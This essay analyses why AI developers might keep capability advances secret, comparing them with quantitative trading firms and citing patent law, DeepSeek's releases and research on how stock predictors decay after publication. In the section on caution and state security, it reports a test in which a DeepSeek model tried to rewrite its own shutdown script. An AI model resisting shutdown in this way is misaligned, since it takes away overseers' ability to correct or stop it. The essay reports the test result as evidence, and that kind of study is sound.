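# Incentives to keep machine learning capability advances secret

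## What an AI developer can keep secret, and why trading firms are the comparison

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models compete partly on what they know about training them. Sometimes a developer finds a method, or trains a model, that lets AI do something new, or do something it could already do at a much lower cost. Such a capability advance is worth money, and the developer can sell it, publish it or keep it for its own use. That choice affects how much everyone else knows about the state of the technology.

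If a company found a much better way to build AI, outsiders might not learn of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, test and safeguard most advanced models, particularly those that companies use only internally. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on what AI companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected the companies to keep such models internal, and only four expected public release. The sample is small and the answers are predictions, but they are reason enough to examine the incentives for secrecy.

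### The fact, the method and access

A developer can withhold the fact that a capability exists, the method that produced it, or access to the model that has it. In practice, developers may withhold some of these and not others. OpenAI sells access to ChatGPT, so any customer can see what the product does. But it treats the weights of its ChatGPT models as trade secrets, as the law professor Camilla Hrdy pointed out in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025). Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Developers can also disclose less about their methods over time while they keep selling their products. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A year later, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), it gave only a rough count of processors and the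 split between two suppliers.

Hiding that a capability exists costs a developer more than hiding the method behind it, because selling the capability reveals it. To keep it secret, the developer has to give up most or all of the revenue from selling it. A developer can instead sell a weaker version and keep the full one for internal deployment (use in its own work), an option *AI Researchers' Views* also raises. Customers then know that the capability exists but not how strong the full version is.

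A developer may withhold an advance temporarily, intending to release it later, or try to keep it secret permanently. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. A company that never publishes a training method is aiming at permanent secrecy, but the secret ends if a rival works out the same method. A long release lag (the time between a model's first internal use and its availability to outsiders) is weak evidence of a motive to conceal, because the delay may reflect testing, a shortage of computing capacity or a wish to get ahead. In a fast-moving field, however, a delay of some months may cover most of the period in which an advance gives its owner a lead, and so provide much of the benefit of permanent secrecy.

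### Secrecy, patents and the trouble with selling an idea

An inventor who wants to keep rivals from using an idea can mainly rely on a patent or a trade secret. A patent gives a monopoly for a fixed term, 20 years in the United States, in exchange for a published description of the invention. It binds even a rival who copied nothing, and *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes infringement as a strict liability offence with few defences. A trade secret requires no publication and has no fixed term. As the law firm Beck Reed Riden summarises it in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, US federal law protects information that has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The firm thinks the weights of the most capable models, and the training methods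 behind them, comfortably qualify.

Trade secrets are vulnerable because the law forbids only improper ways of learning them. It generally permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it, as Hrdy explains in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*. Developers use contracts to limit this. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, restrict reverse engineering by its customers, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law. But contracts don't stop people from changing jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that confidentiality agreements can protect a specific document or number but not the general know-how that a researcher takes to the next employer. A rival may also make the same discovery independently. An economics working paper, *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023), treats this as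 the main argument for patenting, because when several firms are likely to make the same discovery, a patent still protects the first of them and secrecy does not. The argument applies fairly strongly to AI developers, who often work on the same problems at the same time.

The inventor cannot easily avoid the choice by selling the idea to the highest bidder. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave two reasons in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). The first, the disclosure problem, is that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and then he has no need to pay. The second is that even one paying customer can reproduce the information at almost no cost and pass it on, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Arrow concluded that without special legal protection, "the only effective monopoly" is for the owner to use the information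 himself.

Arrow added two qualifications that are important for AI. The owner of an idea may be less able than others to exploit it, and would then earn little by using it privately. Also, any productive use of information reveals some of it.

Selling access to a model avoids much of the disclosure problem, because customers can try the model and judge what its answers are worth without seeing how the developer trained it. Arrow's reasoning therefore applies far more to selling methods than to selling answers, which helps explain why a developer would hide the method while selling the product. But selling access does not fully protect the method. In a post for the Rutgers institute, Hrdy recalls asking a trade secrets panel in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT. Several members laughed, but by 2025 she thought that at least partial reverse engineering was clearly possible.

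### How firms choose in practice

Surveys of companies confirm the preference for secrecy, with some limits. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing. Managers estimated the share of their laboratory's innovations for which each means of protection had been effective over the previous three years. The averages were:

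| Means of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first (lead time) | 53% | 38% |
| Manufacturing capability | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

The column for processes is the closer parallel to AI training, since a process is a way of making something. Outsiders can buy a product and take it apart, but they can't see inside the factory. Cohen and colleagues gave this as the reason secrecy ranks first for processes, and added that patent owners find it harder to detect copying of a process. Even in the drug industry, which is known for its reliance on patents, managers rated patents effective for 50% of new products but only 36% of new processes. They rated secrecy effective for 68% of new processes.

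Cohen and colleagues also asked firms why they had decided not to patent a recent invention. For 24%, the main reason was the information a patent application discloses. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?"

These percentages count innovations, not their value. A firm might protect a tenth of its innovations with patents and earn nine tenths of its profit from them, as Cohen and colleagues warned. The preference for secrecy has also changed over time. In a similar survey from 1983, secrecy did not rank first or second for protecting new products in any of 33 comparable industries. By 1994 it ranked first or second in 24 of them, and the researchers could not say why.

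*Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) found the same pattern in newer data, from US Census surveys covering 2008 to 2015. About 52% of the surveyed firms called trade secrets at least somewhat important, compared with about 35% for patents. Among information technology firms, the figures were 67% and 44%. The sample leaned towards firms that do research. Across all US businesses with five or more employees, only 14% considered trade secrets at all important, and 5% said the same of patents. Firms that valued one form of protection tended to value the others, and firms with patents accounted for about 91% of research spending. A large developer can therefore hold many patents and still keep its best methods secret.

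### Why patents protect training methods poorly

A training method is a procedure for adjusting numbers, and US patent law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical concepts. In April 2025, the federal appeals court for patent cases applied this rule to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. The court held that a patent fails if it merely uses generic machine learning in a new setting, without a specific way of improving the technique, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025).

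Training methods can be eligible for patents, so Wright overstates the case in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that puts training data, model architecture, tuning methods and the knowledge of which approaches failed largely outside patent law. In September 2025 a review panel of the US Patent and Trademark Office considered an application, *Ex parte Desjardins*, for a way to teach a model new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones. The applicant was DeepMind, as Foley & Lardner note in *From Abstract to Applied*, so at least one leading AI developer has thought a training method worth patenting. The panel found the method eligible because it improved how the model itself works, but DeepMind did not win the patent because the panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness under section 103.

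The *Desjardins* route also requires disclosure. Charles Kim's 2025 memorandum to patent examiners, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, explains that an application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise the improvement, and that merely asserting the method works better is not enough. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2024) notes that the office publishes applications 18 months after filing and that about half never lead to a patent. An applicant can therefore reveal its method to rivals without getting a patent. Before a legal reform introduced the 18-month rule, US applications stayed confidential unless the office granted the patent. Boot and Vladimirov found that the reform led some firms to patent less and rely more on secrecy, while others patented more.

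Enforcement is probably the larger obstacle. A rival that copies a training method does so inside its own data centres, and its customers see only the finished model. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Eyes on AI*, asks how a patent owner would detect the copying. Hrdy cites the lawyer Ken Corsello's point that a method qualifies as a trade secret if outsiders cannot readily discover it from the product, but that this also makes patent infringement hard to prove. She adds that US patents, unlike trade secrets, require a human inventor, so a method that an AI system devised entirely on its own could be protected only as a trade secret, which is the weaker protection.

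### How a trading firm earns money from a secret

A developer with a better training method therefore has little to gain from patenting it and could lose a lot by publishing it. The size of that loss is hard to estimate because companies do not report how much they earn from a single method, let alone how much they would earn from it if rivals had it too. In finance, researchers can measure something close to this loss.

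A quantitative trading firm trades by rules that its staff find by analyzing data statistically. For example, they might study decades of prices and company accounts and discover that shares with a certain feature, such as a recent jump in reported profits, tend to outperform other shares over the next month. Such a feature is called a return predictor. The firm buys shares that have the feature and bets against shares that lack it, so that market-wide rises and falls roughly cancel out. Each forecast is only a little better than a coin toss, so the firm makes money by placing thousands of these bets and keeping the cost of each one low.

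The profit from a pattern shrinks when other people trade on it, because their trades move the price. Suppose a share costs $100 today and, according to the pattern, will be worth $102 on average in a month. A firm that alone knows this can buy at about $100 and expect to make $2. When other firms learn the pattern, their buying pushes the price up at once, say to $101.50. Anyone who buys at that price can expect to make only 50 cents, and if trading costs 50 cents, nothing remains. Even a firm with no rivals pushes the price up when it buys too much, which limits how much it can earn from its discovery. Some patterns last longer because the extra return is payment for a risk that most investors prefer to avoid, and competition removes less of that return.

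This makes trading an almost pure case of Arrow's argument. A single buyer could eliminate the rule's profit by trading on it, or pass the rule to others, so selling it makes little sense. Arrow's worry that the owner may be badly placed to exploit the idea hardly applies, since a firm with capital can make money from a forecast without a factory or customers. The firm's remaining problem is keeping the rule secret. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) uses an algorithmic trading company as its example of an organisation with secrets, one that might keep teams in different markets from seeing each other's code.

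Finance, unlike AI, also has a record of profits before and after disclosure. Academics publish patterns that predict returns, and anyone with the price data can compare what a pattern earned before and after publication. The drop, called post-publication decay, gives an estimate of what disclosure costs.

Like trading firms, AI developers may lose profit by disclosing an advance, and the size of that loss may predict what they keep secret. The loss depends on how much of the profit is exclusive value, the part that lasts only while rivals lack the advance. For a trading rule, that is nearly all of it. But a training method that halves the cost of a model still halves it after every competitor has adopted the method. The original developer loses only its edge over them, which may be most of the profit or little of it. If the comparison holds, developers should be fairly open about advances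 that stay profitable after rivals adopt them, and secretive about those that are profitable only while rivals lack them.

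## Three views of what developers will hide

If developers hide the advances that are profitable mainly because rivals lack them, how much they hide depends on how many such advances they have. Some people think the most valuable advances will be of this kind, and expect developers to hide them. Others think developers earn more by showing their advances, because they need customers, investors and staff. Still others doubt that profit decides what developers hide, and point to fear of misuse and the interests of governments.

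### Profit as a reason to hide

Suppose a developer trains a model that can do the work of a skilled AI researcher. Customers would pay for access to it, but serving them would take up processors that the model could use to help develop its successor. People who expect secrecy think that at some level of ability the research becomes worth more than the sales. The developer would then keep its best model for internal use and earn revenue from a weaker one that costs less to run.

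This explains why a developer would withhold access to a model, but not why it would hide the model's existence. The argument for hiding it is that outsiders who found out might act against the developer's interests. Rivals who learned that one company's AI was speeding up its research might spend more to catch up, especially if they thought the winner would take most of the market. A hostile state might try to steal the model and close the gap at once. The developer's own government might order a slowdown or take control of the project.

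Developers do not behave this way today. People who expect secrecy say this is because developers still need outsiders. A famous product attracts recruits, and investors look at revenue and user numbers. Some founders also like releasing things. If AI systems did more of the work, developers would need fewer recruits and could find it easier to keep secrets.

Raising money is the harder problem. Private investors have funded projects costing tens of billions of dollars, such as gas fields and telephone networks, but they knew what they were buying. A developer with a secret advance would face Arrow's disclosure problem again, because investors cannot value what they have not seen, and those who have seen it can talk. In July 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told some prospective investors that they would not be signing agreements as soon as they had expected. Fortune (2026), citing people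 familiar with the matter, reported that one reason was founder Liang Wenfeng's frustration at online reports of his comments to investors in an earlier round. Those comments were about competition between the United States and China, but a technical secret could leak in the same way.

A developer could also finance the work by selling its weaker models, if its lead is large enough that they still beat what rivals offer. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that secrecy depends mainly on the size of this lead. Companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, and Buck thinks competition is largely the cause. OpenAI's lead has shrunk since it launched ChatGPT, and it probably can no longer withhold a leading model for seven months. But if one company pulled ahead, perhaps because its AI was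 speeding up its research, and felt confident of its lead, it would be under less pressure to release. The gap between the products it sold and the models it used internally would then grow.

On this account, quick releases today are weak evidence about what a clear leader would do. But the leader has to know that it is ahead, which may be difficult when its rivals keep secrets too. Buck has heard that OpenAI, which was at first secretive about training models to reason in writing before they answer, wrongly assumed that other companies already knew the method. A developer that underestimates its lead this way would feel more pressure to release than it really faces.

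Buck also describes how developers can reveal less by selling finished applications, such as a research assistant or a coding tool, instead of direct access to a model. Applications bring higher margins and make it harder for customers to tell what the underlying model is doing. A developer can therefore reveal less for commercial reasons, without deciding to conceal anything.

### Trading with the model instead of selling it

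Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, made a more specific prediction in a post quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026). He argued that financial markets would "almost by definition" be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI, and that the first laboratory to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". That, he added, "beats charging for API access", meaning charging customers to connect their own software to a model.

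The reasoning follows Arrow's closely. An AI that is better than people at everything is better at forecasting prices, and the laboratory could trade on its forecasts. If the laboratory sold access instead, every trading firm could use the same forecaster, and the profit would shrink as it does when a trading rule is published. A laboratory that wants to trade on its model therefore has to keep others from using it.

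The case for hiding the model's existence is weaker than the case for withholding access. A rival who hears that a laboratory has an excellent forecasting model still does not know which shares to buy. Secrecy would help mainly by giving rivals less reason to hurry, or by keeping other traders from becoming wary of the laboratory's orders. Trading is also limited in scale, since markets can absorb only so much money at a good return, whereas a developer can sell AI to the whole economy. But Mollick's claim is about making money fast, and a laboratory might trade first and sell later.

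Public talk about AI trading today is a poor guide to what works. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a 2026 newsletter post, Magis notes that people have publicised many trading bots built on language models and that none has shown a lasting edge. The publicity comes mostly from amateurs and outsiders. Professional funds are almost certainly using language models to speed up their research, according to Magis, but they talk about chatbots and office productivity instead. An outsider who did find something that worked would soon learn that trading on it pays better than gaining followers. This is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders would see the same silence if nobody had a working system.

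### Profit as a reason to show

Sceptics of secrecy argue that a model slightly better than its rivals is worth only slightly more, because cheaper competitors, including open-weight models that anyone can download, already do much of what customers want. Greater ability may also bring diminishing returns, because many tasks need only a competent model. If so, a developer that keeps its lead to itself gives up revenue for a modest advantage.

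They also doubt that hiding will ever become advantageous, because the case for secrecy seems to require a sudden jump in ability, which steady improvement would never produce. The reply is that progress can be steady inside a company and look sudden from outside. If a developer releases a model every six months while its internal progress doubles in speed, each release is a bigger step than the last. The release schedule then creates the jump that outsiders see. This reply answers the objection about suddenness but not the one about competition, since rivals might be speeding up too.

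Emanuel Derman (2004), a sceptic from finance who had built mathematical models at Goldman Sachs and Salomon Brothers, complained in the magazine *Risk* that banks had become secretive by reflex. His manager at Salomon once stopped him from speaking at an academic conference about a model that he had developed with colleagues at Goldman and that was already public. The manager said there was "no point in helping the competition". Other managers suppressed small improvements in the pricing of exotic options. They thought these improvements were priceless and unknown to anyone else, but Derman disagreed. He wrote that unique and profitable trading strategies are rare and that hedge funds mostly crowd into the same trades.

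Derman thought firms had often profited from publishing. When Salomon dominated the bond business, it published reports explaining how to value new kinds of bonds and swaps. Clients who learned from the reports began to judge investments by Salomon's measures, came to depend on them, and gave Salomon their business. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that publishes a tool or method that customers then build their work around. In Derman's view, even companies that sold financial models successfully, such as Barra and KMV, were selling infrastructure and organisation as much as the model, so a rival with a copy of the model would have lacked the rest.

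Derman made an exception for any model whose profit could vanish if its owner shared it. Such a model has exclusive value, so he and the people who expect secrecy agree on the principle but differ on how many advances it covers. His examples also suggest that how much a company hides is a poor guide to how much its secrets are worth, since managers may routinely guard ideas that rivals already have.

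Quantitative asset managers made a further argument in The Hedge Fund Journal's *The Paradox of Publishing Research* (2014). Ideas now spread so quickly, they wrote, that someone else is probably working on the same one. A firm that stays silent may see a competitor publish something similar, and will then lose both its exclusivity and the credit. A firm that publishes first keeps some advantage, because rivals need time to build the idea into their own systems, and by then the firm should have new ideas. Publishing also impresses the pension funds and other professional investors who choose between managers.

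How far this holds depends on how long "tomorrow" is. A firm that publishes gives up the profit it would have made until a rival found the idea independently. If that takes a month, the credit may be worth more than the lost profit, but if it takes three years, the firm probably does better by keeping the idea secret. The managers were also describing research they had chosen to publish, and firms have strong reason to choose the research they lose least by sharing.

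A study by David Wehrheim, Stefano Baruffaldi and Markus Simeth, summarised in IESE Insight's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them*, gives better evidence on investors. It looked at firms that lost coverage by financial analysts when brokerage houses merged or closed between 2000 and 2010. Investors then knew less about these firms, for reasons that had little to do with the firms' own research. The firms responded by publishing more scientific papers, but did not significantly increase their earnings forecasts or patent filings. The papers also drew attention, with increases in internet searches for the company's share symbol, news coverage and downloads from financial databases. Wehrheim's explanation is that peer review works like an audit, so investors can trust a paper without understanding the science.

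AI developers raise very large sums, so they have a similar reason to publish, though a working product may now persuade investors better than a journal article. The study shows that firms publish more when investors know less about them, but it does not show that they publish their most valuable findings.

Recruitment gives developers another reason to be open. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern found that scientists accept lower pay from employers that let them publish. Stern compared job offers that the same biologists had received from different employers, so the result is not simply due to differences between the scientists each kind of employer attracts. If AI researchers are similar, a developer that forbids publication has to pay more for the same people, though a rich developer may consider the extra expense small.

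Google apparently decided that openness helped its competitors too much. In May 2023, according to IESE Insight, its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google's work by reading its papers and had used some of the discoveries in ChatGPT. From then on, Google would prioritize keeping findings in-house until its products were on the market. Semafor reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* that by early 2024 other leading companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. These companies still needed customers for their products, so their capabilities stayed largely visible even as they grew more secretive about their methods.

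### DeepSeek, the AI developer that came out of a trading firm

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has run both kinds of business. He built High-Flyer, one of China's largest quantitative trading firms, and then used its money and computers to start an AI developer. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the Chinese outlet 暗涌Waves asked him why a trading firm would want to build large models. Liang answered that the models had no direct connection with finance, which was why he had set up a separate company. DeepSeek published its methods and let anyone download its models, although someone following Mollick's argument might have expected Liang to keep them for trading.

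Liang gave his reasons in a 2024 interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked whether others would quickly copy multi-head latent attention, a design that cut a model's memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. Liang replied that with disruptive technologies, "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that OpenAI's secrecy had not kept others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and the know-how they build up together. He described openness as more cultural than commercial, and said that the company lost nothing by publishing and that technical people take great satisfaction in seeing others follow their work.

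DeepSeek probably lost something by publishing. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, used the training set-up from one of its papers for his own models, so other developers did gain. But DeepSeek also kept most of the benefit. Its design made its model cheaper to run no matter how many others adopted it, and Liang said the company still made a small profit at prices far below those of its competitors. Large Chinese companies cut their prices to match, and he suspected that some were losing money as a result. Liang also said that "there are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost."

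DeepSeek's position in 2024 made openness easier. It had High-Flyer's money and no plans to raise capital. It was also behind. Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same results. A developer that is trying to catch up has fewer exclusive advances to lose and more to gain from attention, so its openness is weak evidence of what a leader would do.

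DeepSeek has since raised outside money, starting with a $7 billion financing that closed in June 2026, according to Fortune. In November the Chinese business site TMTPost, in *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, described a second financing led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and put the sum raised at 105.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek has kept publishing, and in October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users. Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, said the purpose was to speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Gao described the competition in AI as a race against time rather than against rival companies, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026).

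On 2 December DeepSeek added the version of this software that it uses on Huawei's chips. But Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute, told Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that some components of the complete service were not yet public. These include parts of the system that stores earlier results across many machines so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. This system greatly affects cost, since DeepSeek found stored results for 97.2% of the input it received. The company may not have finished preparing the code, but a developer can be sincerely committed to openness and still keep some of its most valuable engineering private.

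### Caution and state security

A developer might also hold back an advance because it is dangerous, even if releasing it would earn more. Examples include skill at breaking into computer systems or designing biological weapons. A developer that sells access to a model can filter requests and cut off abusive customers. It can do neither once it publishes the model's weights, and it cannot take the weights back. People who emphasize caution therefore expect withholding to depend on how dangerous a model is rather than on its commercial value. They also expect developers to restrict access to a dangerous model more often than they hide its existence, since an announcement warns others without giving them the capability.

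DeepSeek published a written policy of this kind in December 2026, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) sets out the terms. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It can release the weights of a model that falls below the strongest open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds that level needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. At the highest tier, DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless it can document a sufficient safety margin.

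The policy treats online service and downloadable weights as separate decisions, so DeepSeek may sell access to a model whose weights it keeps. A practical reason for the distinction is that anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with an attempt to shut it down. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without those safeguards and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

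Yet the same rules would suit a developer that cared only about profit. They are strictest where DeepSeek's model is among the best in the world, which is also where publishing would help rivals most. They relax once someone else releases a stronger open-weight model, when DeepSeek's own release would add little danger but also give away little exclusive value. The timing of releases under this policy therefore can't show whether DeepSeek is motivated by safety or profit. A better test is whether it releases a model that leads the world in mathematics but not in any of the four dangerous areas. The policy should allow that release, but a developer guarding its profits would want to keep the model back.

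Many people distrust talk of caution for this reason. Mollick observed in July 2026 that anyone who doesn't believe the risks are real probably also thinks laboratories invent them "to keep their high margins via regulation". Outsiders can test some of this from what a developer discloses. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from release, it still published evaluation results a month after it began using the model internally, as Buck notes. A company trying to hide the advance from rivals would have stayed silent. But the announcement also advertised Anthropic's abilities, so it doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

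If very capable AI would give a country a large strategic advantage, its government will want to keep the technology from other states, and governments usually run large military projects in secret. Public money could also replace the investors and customers who now give developers a reason to be open. But a government that pays for a project will want to know what it is getting, so officials may know about an advance that the public does not. A developer that fears a government takeover would instead hide its progress from officials first. "State security" can thus lead a developer to hide an advance either on its government's behalf or from that government, and the consequences for oversight are very different.

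### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

- How much of an advance's value does disclosure destroy?
- How long do secrets last?
- Does an advance earn more in the developer's own use or in sale?
- Which motive drives withholding?

Nearly everyone accepts that a developer should guard an advance that would lose all its value if disclosed. People who expect secrecy have to show that important AI advances would lose their value this way, as trading rules do. DeepSeek's cheaper design suggests that some would not, because it kept saving money after others could copy it. But a method that lowers costs is a favourable case for openness. A method that puts one developer's model clearly ahead of all others might lose far more of its value once competitors had it.

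Liang and the people who expect secrecy agree that secrets are temporary, but they differ on how much a developer can do in the meantime. A three-month lead is worth little to a company selling subscriptions in a crowded market, but it could be worth a great deal to a company whose AI does a year's research in that time, if its rivals are not speeding up as well.

Whether a developer earns more by using an advance or by selling it depends partly on what the developer can use it for. DeepSeek raised nearly as much in its first outside financing as High-Flyer's last reported valuation, which ChinaTalk gives as $8 billion. Investors evidently expected a lot from a business that publishes its models, compared with one that trades on private forecasts. But the two figures come from different times and reflect expectations rather than earnings. They also don't measure what a model is worth when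 used for AI research, the use that matters most to the case for secrecy and is hardest for outsiders to value.

Motives are the hardest to establish, because the most capable models tend to be both the most profitable and the most dangerous. The informative cases are those in which profit and caution would lead a developer to act differently. If a developer withholds a harmless method that would make every rival's models cheaper, profit is the likelier motive. Caution is likelier if it refuses to sell a dangerous model that customers would pay for, and does not use the model for its own gain.

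## How much a trading strategy loses once it is published

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, compared the returns from trading on 97 stock predictors before and after journals published them. Relative to the period each original study covered, returns were on average 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

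### The test portfolios and the three periods

The 97 predictors come from 80 studies in finance, accounting and economics journals. McLean and Pontiff included a predictor only if its study had found it statistically significant and anyone could calculate it from public data. Examples include momentum (a share's return over recent months), the ratio of a company's sales to its share price, and an unexpected increase in a company's research spending.

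For most predictors, the researchers ranked all stocks every month and formed a portfolio that bought the 20% with the highest expected returns and sold short the 20% with the lowest. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and profits if the price has fallen by the time they buy it back. The portfolio's return is the difference between the two groups' returns. If the stocks it bought rise by 1.5% in a month and the stocks it sold short rise by 0.9%, the portfolio earns 0.6%.

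They then compared returns over three periods:

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.58% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.26% |

The middle period, between the end of a study's data and its publication, helps separate two reasons a pattern might fade. Researchers who test many patterns will find some that worked only by chance, and these stop working as soon as new data arrive, whether or not anyone reads the study. If a pattern fades because readers trade on it, most of the decline should come after publication.

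The averages in the table imply falls of 31% and 55%. The better-known figures of 26% and 58% come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns and gives more weight to predictors with longer records. McLean and Pontiff could rule out both that returns stay the same after publication and that they disappear, but the estimates are imprecise. Going by the standard errors, the true fall after publication could be anywhere from about 28% to 88%.

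The figures also changed a lot between drafts. In a 2013 version, McLean and Pontiff had 82 predictors and put the falls at about 10% and 35%, with the 10% too small to distinguish from zero. Their main tests left out ten predictors whose original results they could not reproduce. The final version kept such predictors, but this explains little of the increase, since dropping them from the final data gives falls of 28% and 59%. The added predictors and changes in method are more likely causes. Within the 2013 draft, the first fall ranged from under 2% to 20% depending on how they built the portfolios. "About half" is a safer summary of the post-publication fall than 58%.

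### How much of the fall is luck

Suppose a predictor earned 1.00% a month in the original study. At McLean and Pontiff's average rates of decline, it would earn 0.74% after the sample ends and 0.42% after publication. If the first drop is entirely due to luck in the original sample, the predictor's true return before publication was 0.74%, and publication removed 0.32 percentage points of that, or 43%.

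But 26% is an upper bound on luck, because some traders learn about a pattern from conference presentations and online drafts before the journal prints it. The average study was first posted online 44 months after its data ended, a year before the journal version appeared. Trading in the relevant stocks had already risen by then. The 26% therefore includes any returns that early readers' trading removed, which are a cost of disclosure. The smaller the role of luck, the larger that cost. If luck explains none of the drop, the pattern's true return was 1.00% and disclosure removed 58% of it.

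The timing of the first drop suggests that early readers caused some of it. If the drop came only from luck in the original sample, it should appear in the first month of new data. McLean and Pontiff instead found almost no fall in the first 12 months after the sample ended, and then a fall of more than 0.20 points in the remaining months before publication. These periods are short and the returns are noisy, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

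Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann used a different method to estimate the role of luck. They rebuilt 172 published predictors from 15 journals and looked at how noisy the returns were, because a return that is large compared with its noise is unlikely to owe much to luck (CXO Advisory, *Quantifying Snooping Bias in Published Anomalies*). They estimated that luck accounted for about 12% of the returns, according to Jacobs and Müller (2018), *Anomalies across the globe*.

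Jacobs and Müller tested the patterns in major foreign markets. Most of the original studies used American data, so a pattern that was a fluke of those data should not appear in Japan or Germany. After the original samples ended, the patterns earned about two thirds as much abroad as they had in the American samples. Luck therefore accounts for no more than about a third of the original American returns, and probably less, because academics had searched specifically for patterns that work in the United States.

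Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, also found that most predictors are real. They tested 153 predictors on data up to 2019, including a new data set covering 93 countries. About 82% held up, compared with 35% in more pessimistic studies, according to Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable*. Their Bayesian method combines the published evidence with a sceptical starting assumption, which lowers the estimates of unusually high returns. They therefore expect weaker returns after publication even if nobody trades on the research, as CXO Advisory notes. A predictor can pass their test and still earn much less than its discoverers reported.

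Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts reached a much more pessimistic result, which Jacobs and Müller dispute. Linnainmaa and Roberts measured returns on 36 predictors based on company accounts, both before and after the original sample periods. Returns were about 60% lower in both cases than in the original samples. Trading on the studies could not have lowered returns decades before the studies were written, so the two researchers attributed the difference to luck.

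The table below applies each estimate to the 1.00% example. The studies used different predictors, so the table shows only how much the estimated loss depends on luck.

| Share of original return due to luck | Basis | Real return | After publication | Share disclosure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No luck at all | 1.00% | 0.42% | 58% |
| 12% | Chen and Zimmermann | 0.88% | 0.42% | 52% |
| 26% | McLean and Pontiff's upper bound | 0.74% | 0.42% | 43% |
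| 33% | Jacobs and Müller's upper bound | 0.67% | 0.42% | 37% |
| 60% | Linnainmaa and Roberts | 0.40% | 0.42% | None |

Linnainmaa and Roberts's estimate implies that disclosure did not reduce returns. There is good evidence that luck played a smaller role than their estimate suggests, even among predictors based on company accounts. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) searched about 29,000 ratios of accounting figures by computer for patterns in stock returns from 1963 to 1980. From 1981 to 2004, the 20 strongest kinds of pattern earned as much, on average, as they had in the years used to pick them. If the search had mostly found flukes, their returns would have dropped as soon as that first period ended.

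### Signs that traders caused the fall

If people read the studies and traded on them, trading volume should rise as well as prices changing. McLean and Pontiff found that the number of shares traded in the stocks that the strategies buy and sell rose by about 19% after publication, adjusted for the general growth of trading over time.

Short selling is more specific evidence because it shows which way investors were betting. During the original sample periods, short sellers had borrowed more of the stocks that a strategy sells than of the stocks it buys, a difference of 0.14% of the companies' shares. Some investors were therefore already betting the same way before academics described the pattern, although they may have picked these stocks for other reasons. After publication, the difference more than tripled.

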